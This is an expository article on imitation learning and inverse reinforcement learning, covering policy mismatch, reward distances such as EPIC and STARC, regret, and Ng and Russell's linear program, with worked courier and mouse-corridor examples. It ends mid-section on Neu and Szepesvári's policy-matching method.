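# Policy Mismatch: How Well Imitating a Teacher Recovers the Intended Reward

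## Policies, rewards and three ways to measure a mismatch

Imitation learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program, the learner, learns a task from records of a teacher performing it. The teacher, which many papers call the "expert", may be a person or another program. The learner acquires a policy, a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. Policy mismatch is any measured difference between the learner's action probabilities and the teacher's. In the simplest form of imitation learning, the engineer's only goal is to reduce this mismatch to zero.

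Inverse reinforcement learning tries to infer a reward from behaviour. Ordinary reinforcement learning instead starts with the reward, a number attached to each step, and searches for behaviour that collects as much of it as possible. Ng and Russell defined the inverse problem this way in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000), and had two uses in mind, passing on a skill and finding out what a natural system is optimising.

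*A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Arora and Doshi, 2018) illustrates the practical appeal of learning a reward from demonstrations with the example of a car merging into heavy freeway traffic. A designer could write a reward by hand, such as +1 for any action that brings the car's speed closer to that of the car beside it and -1 for any action that does the opposite. This reward covers slowing down to match the traffic, but it omits keeping a safe distance behind one car and not cutting in front of the next. The designer would have to add and tune each such concern by trial and error. Many recordings of real drivers merging already exist, so extracting the reward from them is an appealing alternative.

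A learner can match its teacher's actions without having acquired the teacher's reward. The difference may never show in its behavior as long as the environment stays the same.

### The Markov decision process

Most work on the subject describes the teacher's environment as a Markov decision process. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, write it as $(\mathcal{S}, \mathcal{A}, \tau, \mu_0, R, \gamma)$. Here $\mathcal{S}$ is the set of states and $\mathcal{A}$ the set of actions. The transition function $\tau$ gives the probability of each next state given the current state and action, and $\mu_0$ gives the probability of starting in each state. $R(s,a,s')$ is the reward for taking action $a$ in state $s$ and reaching state $s'$. The discount factor $\gamma$ shrinks later rewards, multiplying a reward $t$ steps away by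 $\gamma^t$.

A courier stands at a junction with a parcel. The left road reaches the customer in 2 steps and the right road in 4. The states are the places along the two roads. She chooses a road at the junction and can only drive on after that. Reward A, the one she is really pursuing, gives her 10 on arrival and subtracts 1 for each step. Skalse and Abate require the discount factor $\gamma$ to lie strictly between 0 and 1, but Gleave and Toyer (2022), in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, also allow $\gamma = 1$ for tasks that end after a fixed number of steps. The courier's task is short, so her rewards are added without discounting ($\gamma = 1$).

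A policy $\pi(a \mid s)$ earns an expected return of

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\sum_{t} \gamma^t R(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1})\right],$$

which is the discounted reward it collects on average from start to finish. The value $V^\pi(s)$ is the same sum counted from state $s$ onwards. The action value

$$Q^\pi(s,a) = \sum_{s'} \tau(s' \mid s,a)\,\big(R(s,a,s') + \gamma V^\pi(s')\big)$$

is what the agent can expect if it takes action $a$ now and follows $\pi$ afterwards, with each next state $s'$ weighted by its probability $\tau(s' \mid s,a)$. Replace "follows $\pi$" with "acts as well as possible" and the result is $Q^*$, which satisfies

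$$Q^*(s,a) = \sum_{s'} \tau(s' \mid s,a)\,\big(R(s,a,s') + \gamma \max_{a'} Q^*(s',a')\big).$$

An optimal policy takes only actions with the highest $Q^*$ in their state. Under reward A, left is worth $10 - 2 = 8$ and right is worth $10 - 4 = 6$, so the optimal courier always goes left. Skalse and Abate point out that a policy can earn the highest possible return and still choose badly in states it never reaches. A recording of the policy contains no information about those states.

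People are rarely this consistent, and many methods assume a soft-optimal teacher instead. Such a teacher maximises reward plus a bonus for randomness,

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\sum_t \gamma^t \big(R(s_t,a_t,s_{t+1}) + \alpha H(\pi(\cdot \mid s_t))\big)\right],$$

where $H$ is the Shannon entropy, largest when all actions are equally likely, and $\alpha$ sets how much the bonus counts. Exactly one policy does this:

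$$\pi(a \mid s) = \frac{\exp\left(Q^{\text{soft}}(s,a)/\alpha\right)}{\sum_{a'} \exp\left(Q^{\text{soft}}(s,a')/\alpha\right)}.$$

$Q^{\text{soft}}$ obeys the same recursion as $Q^*$, but with the maximum replaced by the smoother expression $\alpha \log \sum_{a'} \exp(Q^{\text{soft}}(s',a')/\alpha)$. Better actions are more likely, and no action has probability zero. With $\alpha = 1$ the courier goes left about 88% of the time, and with $\alpha = 0.5$ about 98%. Gleave and Toyer explain that the practical reason for the model is that it lets an algorithm treat a teacher's lapses as random mistakes, which a strictly optimal model does not allow.

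The remaining definition is the occupancy measure, which records how often, with later steps discounted, a policy takes each action in each state. *Generative Adversarial Self-Imitation Learning* (2018) has the usual formula,

$$\rho_\pi(s,a) = \pi(a \mid s)\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t P(s_t = s \mid \pi),$$

and with it the return becomes a plain weighted sum, $J(\pi) = \sum_{s,a} \rho_\pi(s,a)\, r(s,a)$, where $r(s,a)$ is the reward averaged over next states. One can also go backwards. Dividing $\rho(s,a)$ by the total for its state, $\sum_{a'}\rho(s,a')$, gives back the policy, and *Imitation Learning from Imperfect Demonstration* (2019) cites a proof that no other policy has the same occupancy measure. (In a state with no visits the division is zero by zero, so the policy there is anyone's guess.)

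### Two routes from demonstrations to behaviour

Behavioural cloning learns a policy directly from demonstrations, without using a reward. It applies supervised learning to predict the teacher's action from each recorded state. Neu and Szepesvári (2012), in *Apprenticeship Learning using Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Gradient Methods*, call this the direct approach and see its main weakness in the states that the teacher tends to avoid. The demonstrations include few examples of these states, so the fitted policy may be poor there, and a learner that slips into one can make further errors.

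The indirect route infers a reward under which the demonstrations are optimal or nearly so, then runs ordinary reinforcement learning on that reward. It requires more from the engineer, who has to assume a behavioural model, a rule by which the teacher's reward produces the teacher's actions (commonly optimal or soft-optimal), and needs either a description of the environment or a way to sample from it. It also takes more computation. *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2016) describes how the classic algorithms solve a full reinforcement learning problem in an inner loop for each candidate reward. Neu and Szepesvári argue that the indirect route may nevertheless need fewer demonstrations, because knowing how the environment works helps determine what to do in situations the teacher rarely encountered.

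The Gradient's *Learning from humans* relates that Ng and Russell argued for inferring the reward first, instead of copying the policy directly, because the reward defines a task more briefly and robustly and transfers better to new situations. The courier's reward, ten for delivery and minus one per step, fits on one line and would work in any town, while her policy needs an entry for every junction. Arora and Doshi add that even a slight change in the environment, such as noisier transitions, can make a policy useless with no simple way to repair it. The reward still applies after such a change, so the learner can use it to plan again.

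*Reward Transfer from Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a typical case in which engineers record drivers on a closed test track and then deploy the learner on city streets. Imitation may be good enough on the track, but the streets have different transitions, so the engineers need a reward to optimise there.

The argument depends on the recovered reward being the one that transfers. A lecturer at McGill University (2024) lists Ng and Russell's claim among the motivations for the field and labels it a presupposition. According to *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* (2026), a review of how researchers model travellers' route choices, a learned preference for safe roads can be reused for planning when the destination or the network changes, but only if it reflects a stable preference of the traveller. Fitted numbers that instead reflect one city's congestion or the quirks of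 its sensors will not transfer. The review also warns against using a cloned policy to judge what would make travellers better off, because cloning recovers no reward.

Skalse and Abate observe that when inverse reinforcement learning is used only to imitate, it is acceptable for the inferred preferences to be false, as long as they help with the imitation. But if the goal is to learn what someone wants, false preferences are a failure even when the behaviour looks right.

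### Rewards, actions and results

We can judge a learner against its teacher by comparing their rewards, their actions, or what their actions achieve. Arora and Doshi find a weakness in each method.

The simplest-looking method is to compare the rewards directly, by listing each one's value for every possible step and taking the Euclidean distance between the two lists. This distance has little to do with behaviour. Tripling reward A would not change any decision the courier could face, yet it moves the list of rewards for her six steps by about 25.8. *STARC* (Skalse, Motwani and colleagues, 2023) gives the opposite case, in which two rewards are close but rank all policies in reverse order. Any non-constant reward can be scaled down until it is arbitrarily close to its own negative, and the reversed ranking remains.

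A usable distance therefore has to ignore harmless differences. Scale is one. Another is potential shaping, which adds a term built from any function $\Phi$ of the state:

$$R'(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + \gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s).$$

Along a discounted path these additions cancel in pairs, leaving only $-\Phi(s_0)$. That amount depends only on the starting state, so the additions don't change the difference in return between any two policies. *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (2020) introduced a distance called EPIC, which removes the shaping and then takes a correlation, so that scale has no effect either. EPIC doesn't use the transition function, but Skalse and colleagues use it in their STARC distances to also discard any change to the reward that leaves its average over next states the same. They prove that the distance is zero exactly when two rewards rank all policies alike in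 the given environment.

They then tested how well such distances predict the loss from optimising the wrong reward, using 49,152 pairs of rewards in random environments with 32 states and 4 actions. EPIC's correlation with that loss was 0.778, and that of a STARC distance built on the same norm was 0.856. Estimates in continuous environments are rougher. In a simulated arm-reaching task, a reward that differed from the original only by shaping should have had a distance of 0, but the estimate was about 0.90. The ranking is more trustworthy than the distances themselves in such settings, as the estimates were still in the right order, with 1.26 for a reward with a second, false target and 1.71 for the negated reward.

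Comparing actions means measuring the policy mismatch. Neu and Szepesvári use a squared loss,

$$\sum_{s,a} \mu_E(s)\,\big(\pi(a \mid s) - \pi_E(a \mid s)\big)^2,$$

where $\pi_E$ is the teacher's policy and $\mu_E(s)$ is the share of the teacher's time spent in state $s$. In practice they replace both with counts from the recording. The weights keep attention on situations the teacher really met, and they also mean that a disagreement in a state the teacher never visits costs nothing.

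Arora and Doshi object that a difference in a single state can be decisive but barely change the mismatch. Suppose the courier always goes left at the junction, and a learner goes right one time in ten. The junction accounts for half of the courier's steps, so the mismatch is $0.5 \times (0.1^2 + 0.1^2) = 0.01$, and the average loss is 0.2 of reward A. If the right road instead led to a crash worth -1,000, the mismatch would still be 0.01, but the average loss would be about 100.

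That loss is the regret: how much less of the intended reward a policy earns than the best available policy,

$$\text{regret}(\pi) = \max_{\pi'} J(\pi') - J(\pi).$$

Returns here are always measured on the intended reward, whatever reward the learner trained on. Skalse and colleagues divide regret by the gap between the best and worst possible returns, which makes different tasks comparable. Arora and Doshi measure the shortfall from the teacher's performance rather than from the best possible. The two versions agree if the teacher is optimal, but a learner that perfectly copies a mediocre teacher has no shortfall by Arora and Doshi's measure and may still have high regret by the other. Both versions require knowing the intended reward, so regret usually can't be calculated outside experiments in which the researchers wrote that reward themselves.

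The algorithm in Abbeel and Ng's *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2004) may never find the teacher's reward, but it still performs close to the teacher on that reward. The occupancy measure helps explain why. Return is occupancy times reward, so a learner with the teacher's occupancy measure gets the same return as the teacher on every reward function, including the unknown one. This guarantee holds for the environment in which the two were compared.

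### The courier and the blocked road

Suppose an inverse reinforcement learning program observes the courier going left and infers reward B, which gives 8 for entering the left road and 0 for anything else. Many other rewards also fit her choice. A learner trained on B also goes left, so its policy mismatch and regret are both zero.

Then roadworks close the left road. The second step along it now ends at a barrier, and the trip ends there without a delivery.

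| Map | Road taken | Return on reward A | Return on reward B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open | Left | 8 | 8 |
| Open | Right | 6 | 0 |
| Left road blocked | Left | -2 | 8 |
| Left road blocked | Right | 6 | 0 |

An agent that knows the new map and plans with reward A goes right and earns 6. If it plans with reward B instead, it goes left, because reward B still gives 8 for entering the left road, and it earns -2 under reward A. The cloned policy has "left" stored for the junction and no reward to plan with, so it also goes left. The reward B agent and the cloned policy both have a regret of 8, so the extra work of inferring reward B and planning with it did not improve on cloning.

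Whether a good distance between rewards would have given warning depends on the map used to compute it. Skalse and colleagues prove their theorems for discount factors below 1, but a task this small can be worked out by hand. Their simplest method replaces each reward with the advantage of each action over the average result of some fixed policy, such as a driver who picks roads by coin toss. On the open map, this driver averages 7 under reward A, so the advantages are +1 for left and -1 for right. Under reward B the average is 4, and the advantages are +4 and -4. The two pairs are identical once rescaled to the same length, so the distance is zero. On the blocked map, the advantages are -4 for left and +4 for right under reward A, but still +4 and -4 under reward B, so the two rewards are as far apart as this distance allows. Skalse and colleagues suggest using the transitions of the environment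 in which the learner will be evaluated, which here means finding out about the roadworks first.

The same problem can arise with a less odd reward than B. Suppose the program recovers reward A correctly but stores it by state and action, leaving out where each step ends. The second stretch of the left road then has a reward of 9, which is the 10 for arriving minus the 1 for the step. On the open map, this matches reward A exactly. On the blocked map, the reward for driving that stretch is still 9, even though the car now drives into the barrier, so the best plan is again to go left. Skalse and Abate note that the two ways of writing a reward, with and without the end state, are equivalent only relative to one transition function.

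They also show that for the standard behavioural models the leftover ambiguity is harmless as long as the learner stays in the environment of the demonstrations, but that safe transfer to other environments is not guaranteed. More varied demonstrations can help. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut et al., 2026) builds on earlier findings that rewards transfer when the teacher has acted under sufficiently different transitions. A single recording of the courier on a day with roadworks would have shown her turning right, which no agent maximising reward B would do.

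## A grid world in which many rewards explain the same policy

The courier's left turn fitted at least two different rewards. In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, Ng and Russell characterise all the rewards that fit a policy. They start with a finite set of states, known transitions, and an optimal teacher whose choice in every state is observed. Even under these conditions, which are about as favourable as a learner could have, a large set of rewards fits the policy, so they add two rules of thumb for choosing one.

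The rewards here are simpler in form than the courier's. The agent collects a reward $R(s)$ on each step it spends in state $s$, and the vector $R$ lists the rewards for all states.

### Which rewards fit

Zhu, Zhang and Boedecker (2025), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Convex Optimization*, derive the condition step by step. They first relabel the actions in each state so that the teacher's choice is always called $a_1$. In a maze, $a_1$ may mean "up" in one cell and "left" in the next. For each action $a$, each row of the matrix $P_a$ corresponds to a state and lists the probabilities of the next states after taking $a$ there.

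The teacher's values then satisfy $V = R + \gamma P_{a_1} V$, and solving for $V$ gives

$$V = (I - \gamma P_{a_1})^{-1} R,$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix. The inverse exists whenever $\gamma$ is below 1. It equals $I + \gamma P_{a_1} + \gamma^2 P_{a_1}^2 + \dots$, so each row contains the discounted number of visits the teacher will pay to every state from a given starting point.

A policy is optimal exactly when no single departure from it pays. Suppose the teacher tries another action $a$ once and then goes back to $a_1$ for good. The reward of the current state is the same either way, so only the value of the next state matters, and the teacher is optimal if $P_{a_1}V$ is at least as large as $P_a V$ in every state. Substituting for $V$ gives Ng and Russell's condition:

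$$(P_{a_1} - P_a)(I - \gamma P_{a_1})^{-1} R \succeq 0 \quad \text{for every } a \neq a_1,$$

where $\succeq$ means that the inequality holds in each state separately. From right to left, $R$ is the list of rewards, the inverse converts it into values under the teacher's policy, and the first bracket compares where $a_1$ leads with where $a$ leads.

Consider a mouse in a corridor of three cells. It can run left or right, a run into an end wall leaves it where it is, and it always runs right. With $\gamma = 0.5$ the condition becomes three inequalities:

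$$-R_1 + \tfrac12 R_2 + \tfrac12 R_3 \ge 0, \qquad -R_1 - \tfrac12 R_2 + \tfrac32 R_3 \ge 0, \qquad R_3 - R_2 \ge 0.$$

Every reward that never decreases from left to right passes, and so do some that dip in the middle, such as $(0.4, 0, 1)$. Multiplying a passing reward by a positive number, or adding the same constant to every cell, gives another passing reward. The all-zero reward passes for any teacher in any environment, because every policy earns zero.

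The zero reward is at least easy to spot, because every policy is optimal under it. A copying reward, which gives 1 for the teacher's action and 0 for any other, is harder to catch. It needs a reward that depends on the action as well as the state, and Xu, Doshi-Velez and Hsu (2025), in *On the Effective Horizon of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give the full set of fitting rewards for that case. A reward fits a deterministic teacher $\pi_E$ if and only if it has the form

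$$r(s,a) = -\zeta(s,a)\,\mathbf{1}[\pi_E(a \mid s) = 0] + V(s) - \gamma \sum_{s'} \tau(s' \mid s,a)\, V(s'),$$

where $V$ is any function of the state and $\zeta$ is any non-negative penalty, charged only on actions the teacher never takes. Setting $\zeta = 1$ and $V = 1/(1-\gamma)$ everywhere makes the last two terms add up to 1, and the result is the copying reward.

Under this reward the teacher's action beats every other by exactly 1 in every state. A learner trained on it reproduces the teacher's policy perfectly, so its policy mismatch would be zero. But the reward contains no information about the task beyond the policy. Because $V$ is constant, the transitions drop out of the formula. On the courier's blocked map, an agent that maximises the copying reward would therefore still go left. Training on the copying reward amounts to behavioural cloning with a reinforcement learning step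 added.

### Two rules for choosing one reward

Ng and Russell's first rule favours the reward that separates the teacher's policy most sharply from the alternatives. In each state it measures the gap between the teacher's action and the next-best one, and it adds up these gaps. The second rule favours small rewards, through a penalty on the sum of their absolute values (the L1 norm), which tends to leave most states at exactly zero. Together they give the problem

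$$\max_R \; \sum_{s} \min_{a \neq a_1} \Big[(P_{a_1}(s) - P_a(s))(I - \gamma P_{a_1})^{-1} R\Big] - \lambda \sum_s |R(s)|,$$

subject to the condition above and to $|R(s)| \le R_{\max}$ in every state. $P_a(s)$ is the row of $P_a$ for state $s$, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of the penalty. Without the bound $R_{\max}$, one could often widen the gaps forever by scaling the reward up.

A few extra variables turn the minimum and the absolute values into linear inequalities. The problem is then a linear program, a type of optimisation that standard software solves exactly. *On the Correctness and Sample Complexity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2019) recasts a similar problem as a support vector machine, a classifier that looks for the widest gap between two groups. The paper claims formal guarantees for this formulation and leaves continuous states to future work.

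The corridor has only one alternative action, so the sum of the gaps is $-2R_1 - R_2 + 3R_3$. Each unit of reward or punishment incurs a penalty of $\lambda$. With $R_{\max} = 1$, a cell therefore gets a non-zero reward only if its coefficient is larger than $\lambda$ in absolute value.

| Penalty weight $\lambda$ | Chosen reward for cells 1, 2, 3 | Gap in cells 1, 2, 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Below 1 | -1, -1, 1 | 1, 3, 2 |
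| Between 1 and 2 | -1, 0, 1 | 1.5, 2.5, 1 |
| Between 2 and 3 | 0, 0, 1 | 0.5, 1.5, 1 |
| Above 3 | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

The mouse's behaviour is the same in every row. The first reward describes an animal that dislikes two of the cells, while the third describes one that merely likes the last cell. This difference comes entirely from the weight the engineer chose. Zhu and colleagues prove that there is always a critical weight, here 3, above which the answer is the zero reward. They suggest searching for a weight just below it, which yields what they call the simplest reward. The engineer also chooses the bound $R_{\max}$, which according to them affects the size of the non-zero entries but not which entries are non-zero.

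### Working from recordings

The linear program needs the teacher's action in every state and one set of inequalities per state, so it can't be applied directly to, say, a car whose position and speed vary continuously. Parr's lecture slides, *Learning From Observing Behavior* (2024), list Ng and Russell's adjustments for continuous states. Ng and Russell write the reward as a weighted sum of features, $R(s) = \alpha_1\phi_1(s) + \dots + \alpha_d\phi_d(s)$, and impose the inequalities only at a sample of states. They also bound the weights and replace the hard constraints with a penalty for breaking them, because there may be no weights that make the teacher exactly optimal.

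When the learner has only recorded runs, it compares whole policies instead of single actions. The value of a policy from the starting state is also a weighted sum, with the same weights $\alpha_i$ applied to the discounted total of each feature. The learner can estimate those totals by averaging over runs. The Gradient describes an algorithm that starts with a list containing one random policy. In each round, the algorithm solves a linear program for the weights that put the teacher furthest ahead of the policies on the list, runs ordinary reinforcement learning on the resulting reward, and adds the new policy to the list. It stops after a large number of rounds.

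In the corridor, suppose all runs start in cell 1, each cell has its own feature, and the first rival always runs left. The teacher's discounted visits to the three cells are 1, 0.5 and 0.5, and the rival's are 2, 0 and 0. With weights between -1 and 1, the reward $(-1, 1, 1)$ gives the widest gap between the teacher's value and the rival's. Running right is optimal under this reward, but so is pacing between cells 2 and 3. If reinforcement learning returns the pacing policy and it is added as a second rival, the weights stay the same, because the first rival pushes the weight on cell 2 up more than the second pushes it down. The weight on cell 2 would turn negative only after three more pacing rivals were added.

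Parr calls the original algorithm an important first step, but not very practical or efficient. Abbeel and Ng later built on the same comparison of feature totals by trying to match the totals directly.

### What the experiments recovered

*Inverse Reinforcement Learning Experiments*, a public code repository by Shaz-5, re-implements Ng and Russell's three experiments and describes their set-ups. The first uses a 5 by 5 grid. The agent starts in the lower left corner and heads for the upper right, where the episode ends. It can move in four directions, but 30% of the time it moves in a random direction instead. Only one state carries a reward. Ng and Russell's condition consists of 75 inequalities on the 25 unknown rewards, one for each of the three alternative actions in each cell.

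Shaz-5 found that the recovered reward closely approximated the true one, but does not quantify the similarity. The experiment tests only the reward, because the linear program requires the teacher's policy to be optimal under any reward it returns.

In the second experiment, an underpowered car has to get to the top of a hill. The true reward is -1 per step until it arrives. The state consists of the car's position and velocity, but the learner's reward depends only on position, through 26 bell-shaped (Gaussian) features. Shaz-5 reports that the learned reward captures the structure of the true one, but gives no comparison of policies.

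The third experiment uses only sampled runs, in a continuous version of the grid. The state is a point in a unit square, and each action moves the agent 0.2 in the intended direction, plus noise. The true reward is 1 inside a square of side 0.2 in the top right corner and 0 elsewhere. Shaz-5 describes the solutions as reasonable, but this doesn't specify how close the recovered reward or policy was to the original.

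Zhu and colleagues give firmer numbers for a larger grid of 16 by 16 cells. Their agent can also stay put, and 10% of its moves are random. With $\lambda = 2$ and $R_{\max} = 100$, the linear program took 1.65 seconds. The recovered reward had a cosine similarity of 0.85 with the true one, where 1 means the two are proportional. The optimal policy under the recovered reward agreed with the teacher's in 94% of the 256 states, so it differed in about 15.

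Ties between actions probably explain that remainder. The constraints guarantee that the teacher's policy is optimal under the recovered reward, but they allow a gap of zero between the teacher's action and another. When two actions are equally good, a planner may pick the one the teacher did not. Both the reward and the policy were close in this experiment, but not exact.

### When the rules do not suit the task

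In Shaz-5's first and third set-ups, a single place carries all the reward, which is the kind of task the sparsity penalty favours. The hill-climbing car is a less obvious case because its true reward is −1 on every step before the goal and 0 at the goal. Adding 1 everywhere would make the reward 1 at the goal and 0 elsewhere. With discounting, and if the car stays at the goal for good, this shift doesn't change the best behaviour. It does change the penalty, which therefore depends partly on an arbitrary choice of which reward level to call zero.

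Tasks with several sources of reward cause serious problems. If the mouse has cheese worth 1 in the last cell and a crumb worth 0.5 in the middle one, both replenished on every step, running right is still optimal, so its behaviour is unchanged. But no row of the table gives the middle cell a positive value, so the true reward, $(0, 0.5, 1)$, is missing. If a wall then separates cells 2 and 3, a mouse starting in cell 1 should move to the crumb and stay there, which is worth 0.5. An agent with the supposedly simplest reward, $(0, 0, 1)$, can't reach anything it values and has no reason to move. If it stays in cell 1, its regret is 0.5. The reward $(-1, 0, 1)$ would send it to the crumb, but only because it punishes being in cell 1.

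The margin rule is based on a different assumption, that the teacher's choices are clear-cut. Even when the teacher chooses between two roads that are almost equally good, the rule selects a reward that makes the difference in their values as large as the constraints and the penalty allow. The learner still chooses the same road as the teacher on the original map. But if the length of one road changed slightly, the teacher might switch roads when the learner would not.

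Zhu and colleagues describe a third kind of failure, in which no single useful reward fits the teacher. Their example is a snake on a 48 by 48 grid that chases one target until it catches it, after which another appears elsewhere. The snake leaves the same cell in different directions at different times, so imposing the optimality condition on the whole recording is likely to make the linear program return the zero reward. They instead cut the recording wherever the target changes and solve a separate problem for each piece, restricting the inequalities to the states visited in that piece. They supplied the cutting points themselves in the demonstration, but an experimenter watching a real animal would have to estimate them.

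### Representation and experiment

Some of the ambiguities in the corridor matter and others do not. Amin and Singh (2016) separate the two kinds in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. Representational unidentifiability covers the constant reward, which fits every policy, and changes of scale or zero point. For example, the rewards $(1, 2, 3, 4)$ and $(0, 1/3, 2/3, 1)$ produce the same optimal policies in every environment, so the difference between them does not matter. Experimental unidentifiability arises when two rewards lead to different behaviour in some environment, but not in the one where the learner watched the teacher.

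In one example, an agent in a maze takes the shortest path to a cell x from wherever it starts. It may be that only x has a reward, or that another cell, y, has a smaller one and the agent passes through y when that adds no steps. Moving the walls shows which explanation is right. In one altered maze, the agent's route shows that y has a reward. In another, the agent goes to y when x is at least 11 steps away and y is at most 4. A learner that had inferred a reward only at x would have gone to x instead.

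Amin and Singh prove that an experimenter who can arrange any transitions can quickly eliminate experimental unidentifiability. The experimenter first finds the best and worst states by having the agent choose between pairs of states, many pairs at a time. For every other state, the agent then chooses between staying there and a gamble that leads to the worst state with probability $\alpha$ and to the best with probability $1 - \alpha$. On a scale from 0 (worst) to 1 (best), a state worth 0.25 is as good as the gamble when $\alpha = 0.75$. The experimenter can find the $\alpha$ that makes the two options equal for each state, working on all states at once, by repeatedly halving the range of possible values. The number of experiments grows only as $\log(d/\epsilon)$, where $d$ is the number of states and $\epsilon$ is the acceptable error.

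Few experimenters have such powers, so Amin and Singh also tried a case in which the experimenter can only build walls in a 10 by 10 grid. One cell had a reward of 10, five cells had 1, and the rest had 0. As a baseline, they applied Ng and Russell's two rules to one maze at a time, using 100 random mazes and ten penalty weights for each. They measured the largest error in any cell, and even the best combination averaged above 5. Guessing a reward of 5 for every cell, which gives no information about the task, would have produced an error of exactly 5. The measure is harsh because one bad cell determines the score, but the learner did have the teacher's complete policy.

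Their alternative is to choose each new maze so that the teacher's response rules out as many of the remaining rewards as possible. They prove that this greedy procedure needs only a logarithmic factor more experiments than the best possible plan, and they report that it identified the reward effectively in the grid.

### Learning from surprises

In *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Amin, Jiang and Singh (2017) study an agent that acts for the same human in a series of tasks. In each task, the human's reward is the sum of a known reward $R_t$ for that task and an unknown reward $\theta_\star$ that stays the same across tasks. For a self-driving car, $R_t$ might reward completing a parallel parking manoeuvre, while $\theta_\star$ might reward courtesy, such as not boxing in the neighbouring cars.

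When the agent may choose the tasks, it can again find the hidden reward by repeated halving. In each state of the chosen environment, one action stays there and the other leads to a reference state with reward 0. If the human stays, $\theta_\star(s) + R_t(s)$ must be at least 0, and if the human leaves, it must be at most 0. The agent then adjusts $R_t(s)$ and asks for another demonstration. Each demonstration halves the uncertainty in every state at once, so if the hidden rewards lie between -1 and 1, seven demonstrations are enough to estimate them all to within 0.01. Because the task reward is known, it also fixes the scale of the hidden reward, so only the choice of zero point remains ambiguous.

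The guarantee is weaker when the agent can't choose its tasks. If the same task keeps returning with no task reward, the agent can't identify $\theta_\star$, as in Ng and Russell's setting, although it can do the task perfectly by copying the first demonstration. Amin and colleagues therefore count surprises, meaning tasks in which the agent's policy falls short of the human's by more than $\epsilon$. Their algorithm keeps an ellipsoid of possible rewards and acts on the reward at its centre. After each surprise, the human demonstrates the right policy, which rules out about half the ellipsoid, and the algorithm fits a new ellipsoid around the rest.

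Even if an adversary picks the tasks, the total number of surprises is at most of the order of $d^2\log(d/\epsilon)$, where $d$ is now the number of unknown reward values. That can still be a lot. For a 25-cell grid with one cell as reference, the theory guarantees only that each surprise shrinks the ellipsoid's volume by about 2%.

### The horizon the learner assumes

All these methods assume the teacher's discount factor is known. A learner that gets it wrong may exclude the intended reward before it has seen any data. If the mouse's real reward is $(0.4, 0, 1)$, the inequality for cell 1 becomes $-0.4 + \gamma \ge 0$. A learner that assumes $\gamma = 0.5$ keeps this reward as a candidate, while one that assumes $\gamma = 0.3$ rejects it, because a mouse that short-sighted would not give up 0.4 to cross an empty cell.

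Xu and colleagues nevertheless found that a discount factor below the true one often produces a policy closer to the teacher's. Their explanation is overfitting. A longer horizon makes more policies optimal under some reward, so a learner with few demonstrations has more ways to fit them by accident. For a true discount factor $\gamma_0$ and an assumed one $\gamma$, they prove that with probability at least $1 - \delta$ the loss in value is no more than

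$$\frac{2R_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}\sqrt{\frac{1}{2N}\log\frac{|\mathcal{S}||\Pi_\gamma|}{2\delta}} + \frac{\gamma_0 - \gamma}{(1-\gamma_0)(1-\gamma)}R_{\max}.$$

$N$ is the number of demonstrated state-action pairs, $|\mathcal{S}|$ the number of states, and $|\Pi_\gamma|$ the number of policies that can be optimal at the assumed horizon. The first term, from errors in the reward, grows with $\gamma$. The second term, from planning over too short a horizon, shrinks to zero as $\gamma$ approaches $\gamma_0$. The bound is more useful for explaining why an intermediate $\gamma$ might be best than for predicting the loss. With $\gamma_0 = 0.99$ and $\gamma = 0.9$, the second term alone is 90 times $R_{\max}$, and the largest possible loss is 100 times $R_{\max}$.

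The researchers tested the idea on four tasks with a true discount factor of 0.99. Two were grid worlds with rewards only at scattered goals, one with 10 by 10 cells and 4 goals, the other with 15 by 15 cells and 6 goals. The other two were "object worlds", where a cell's reward depends on the objects near it, linearly in one task and non-linearly in the other. For each task, they generated ten environments and ran both Ng and Russell's linear program and a maximum-entropy method, which assumes the teacher acts somewhat randomly. To choose the discount factor, they tried 20 values on 80% of the demonstrations and kept the one that best predicted the teacher's actions in the other 20%.

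The best discount factor was below 0.99 in all four tasks, for both methods and every amount of data. With few demonstrations, the number of states with a wrong action generally fell to a minimum as the assumed horizon grew, then rose steeply. The best discount factor was high when data was very scarce, fell as more was added, and later rose again. Choosing it using held-out demonstrations worked almost as well as choosing it using the teacher's full policy.

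Xu and colleagues counted wrong actions in these experiments, not errors in the reward, and a recovered reward can produce few wrong actions while still differing from the intended one. With plentiful data, the linear program made few mistakes even at very small discount factors, which they attribute to its matching the teacher step by step. As $\gamma$ goes to 0, the transition term in their formula for the fitting rewards vanishes. The only remaining requirement is that the teacher's action have the highest immediate reward in each state, so every reward that fits is a variant of the copying reward.

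## Tuning a reward until the learner's policy matches the teacher's

Ng and Russell's rules choose among the rewards that fit the teacher's behaviour by the gaps in value between actions and by the size of the reward. Neu and Szepesvári judge a reward only by the policy it leads to. Their method, first published in 2007, adjusts the reward until an agent that plans with it acts as much like the teacher as possible. In *Training Parsers by Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2008), they describe the reward in this method as only a way of parameterising the available policies.

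The method uses a reward because planning with it also yields actions in the states the teacher avoids, where behavioral cloning is weakest. It therefore combines a loss function from supervised learning with policies derived from a reward, as in inverse reinforcement learning.

### One round of the method

The learner knows the transitions and has a recording of the teacher. In the experiments, the reward is a weighted sum of features, $r_\theta(s,a) = \theta_1\phi_1(s,a) + \dots + \theta_d\phi_d(s,a)$, and the learner has to find the weights $\theta$. Each round starts by solving the decision problem for the current weights, which gives the optimal action values $Q^*_\theta$. The learner then turns these values into a Boltzmann policy,

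$$\pi_\theta(a \mid s) = \frac{\exp\left(\beta Q^*_\theta(s,a)\right)}{\sum_b \exp\left(\beta Q^*_\theta(s,b)\right)},$$

where a larger $\beta$ brings the policy closer to always taking the best action. This looks like the soft-optimal policy, but the action values differ. $Q^*_\theta$ assumes that the agent will act perfectly from the next step onwards, while $Q^{\text{soft}}$ allows for randomness in later steps too.

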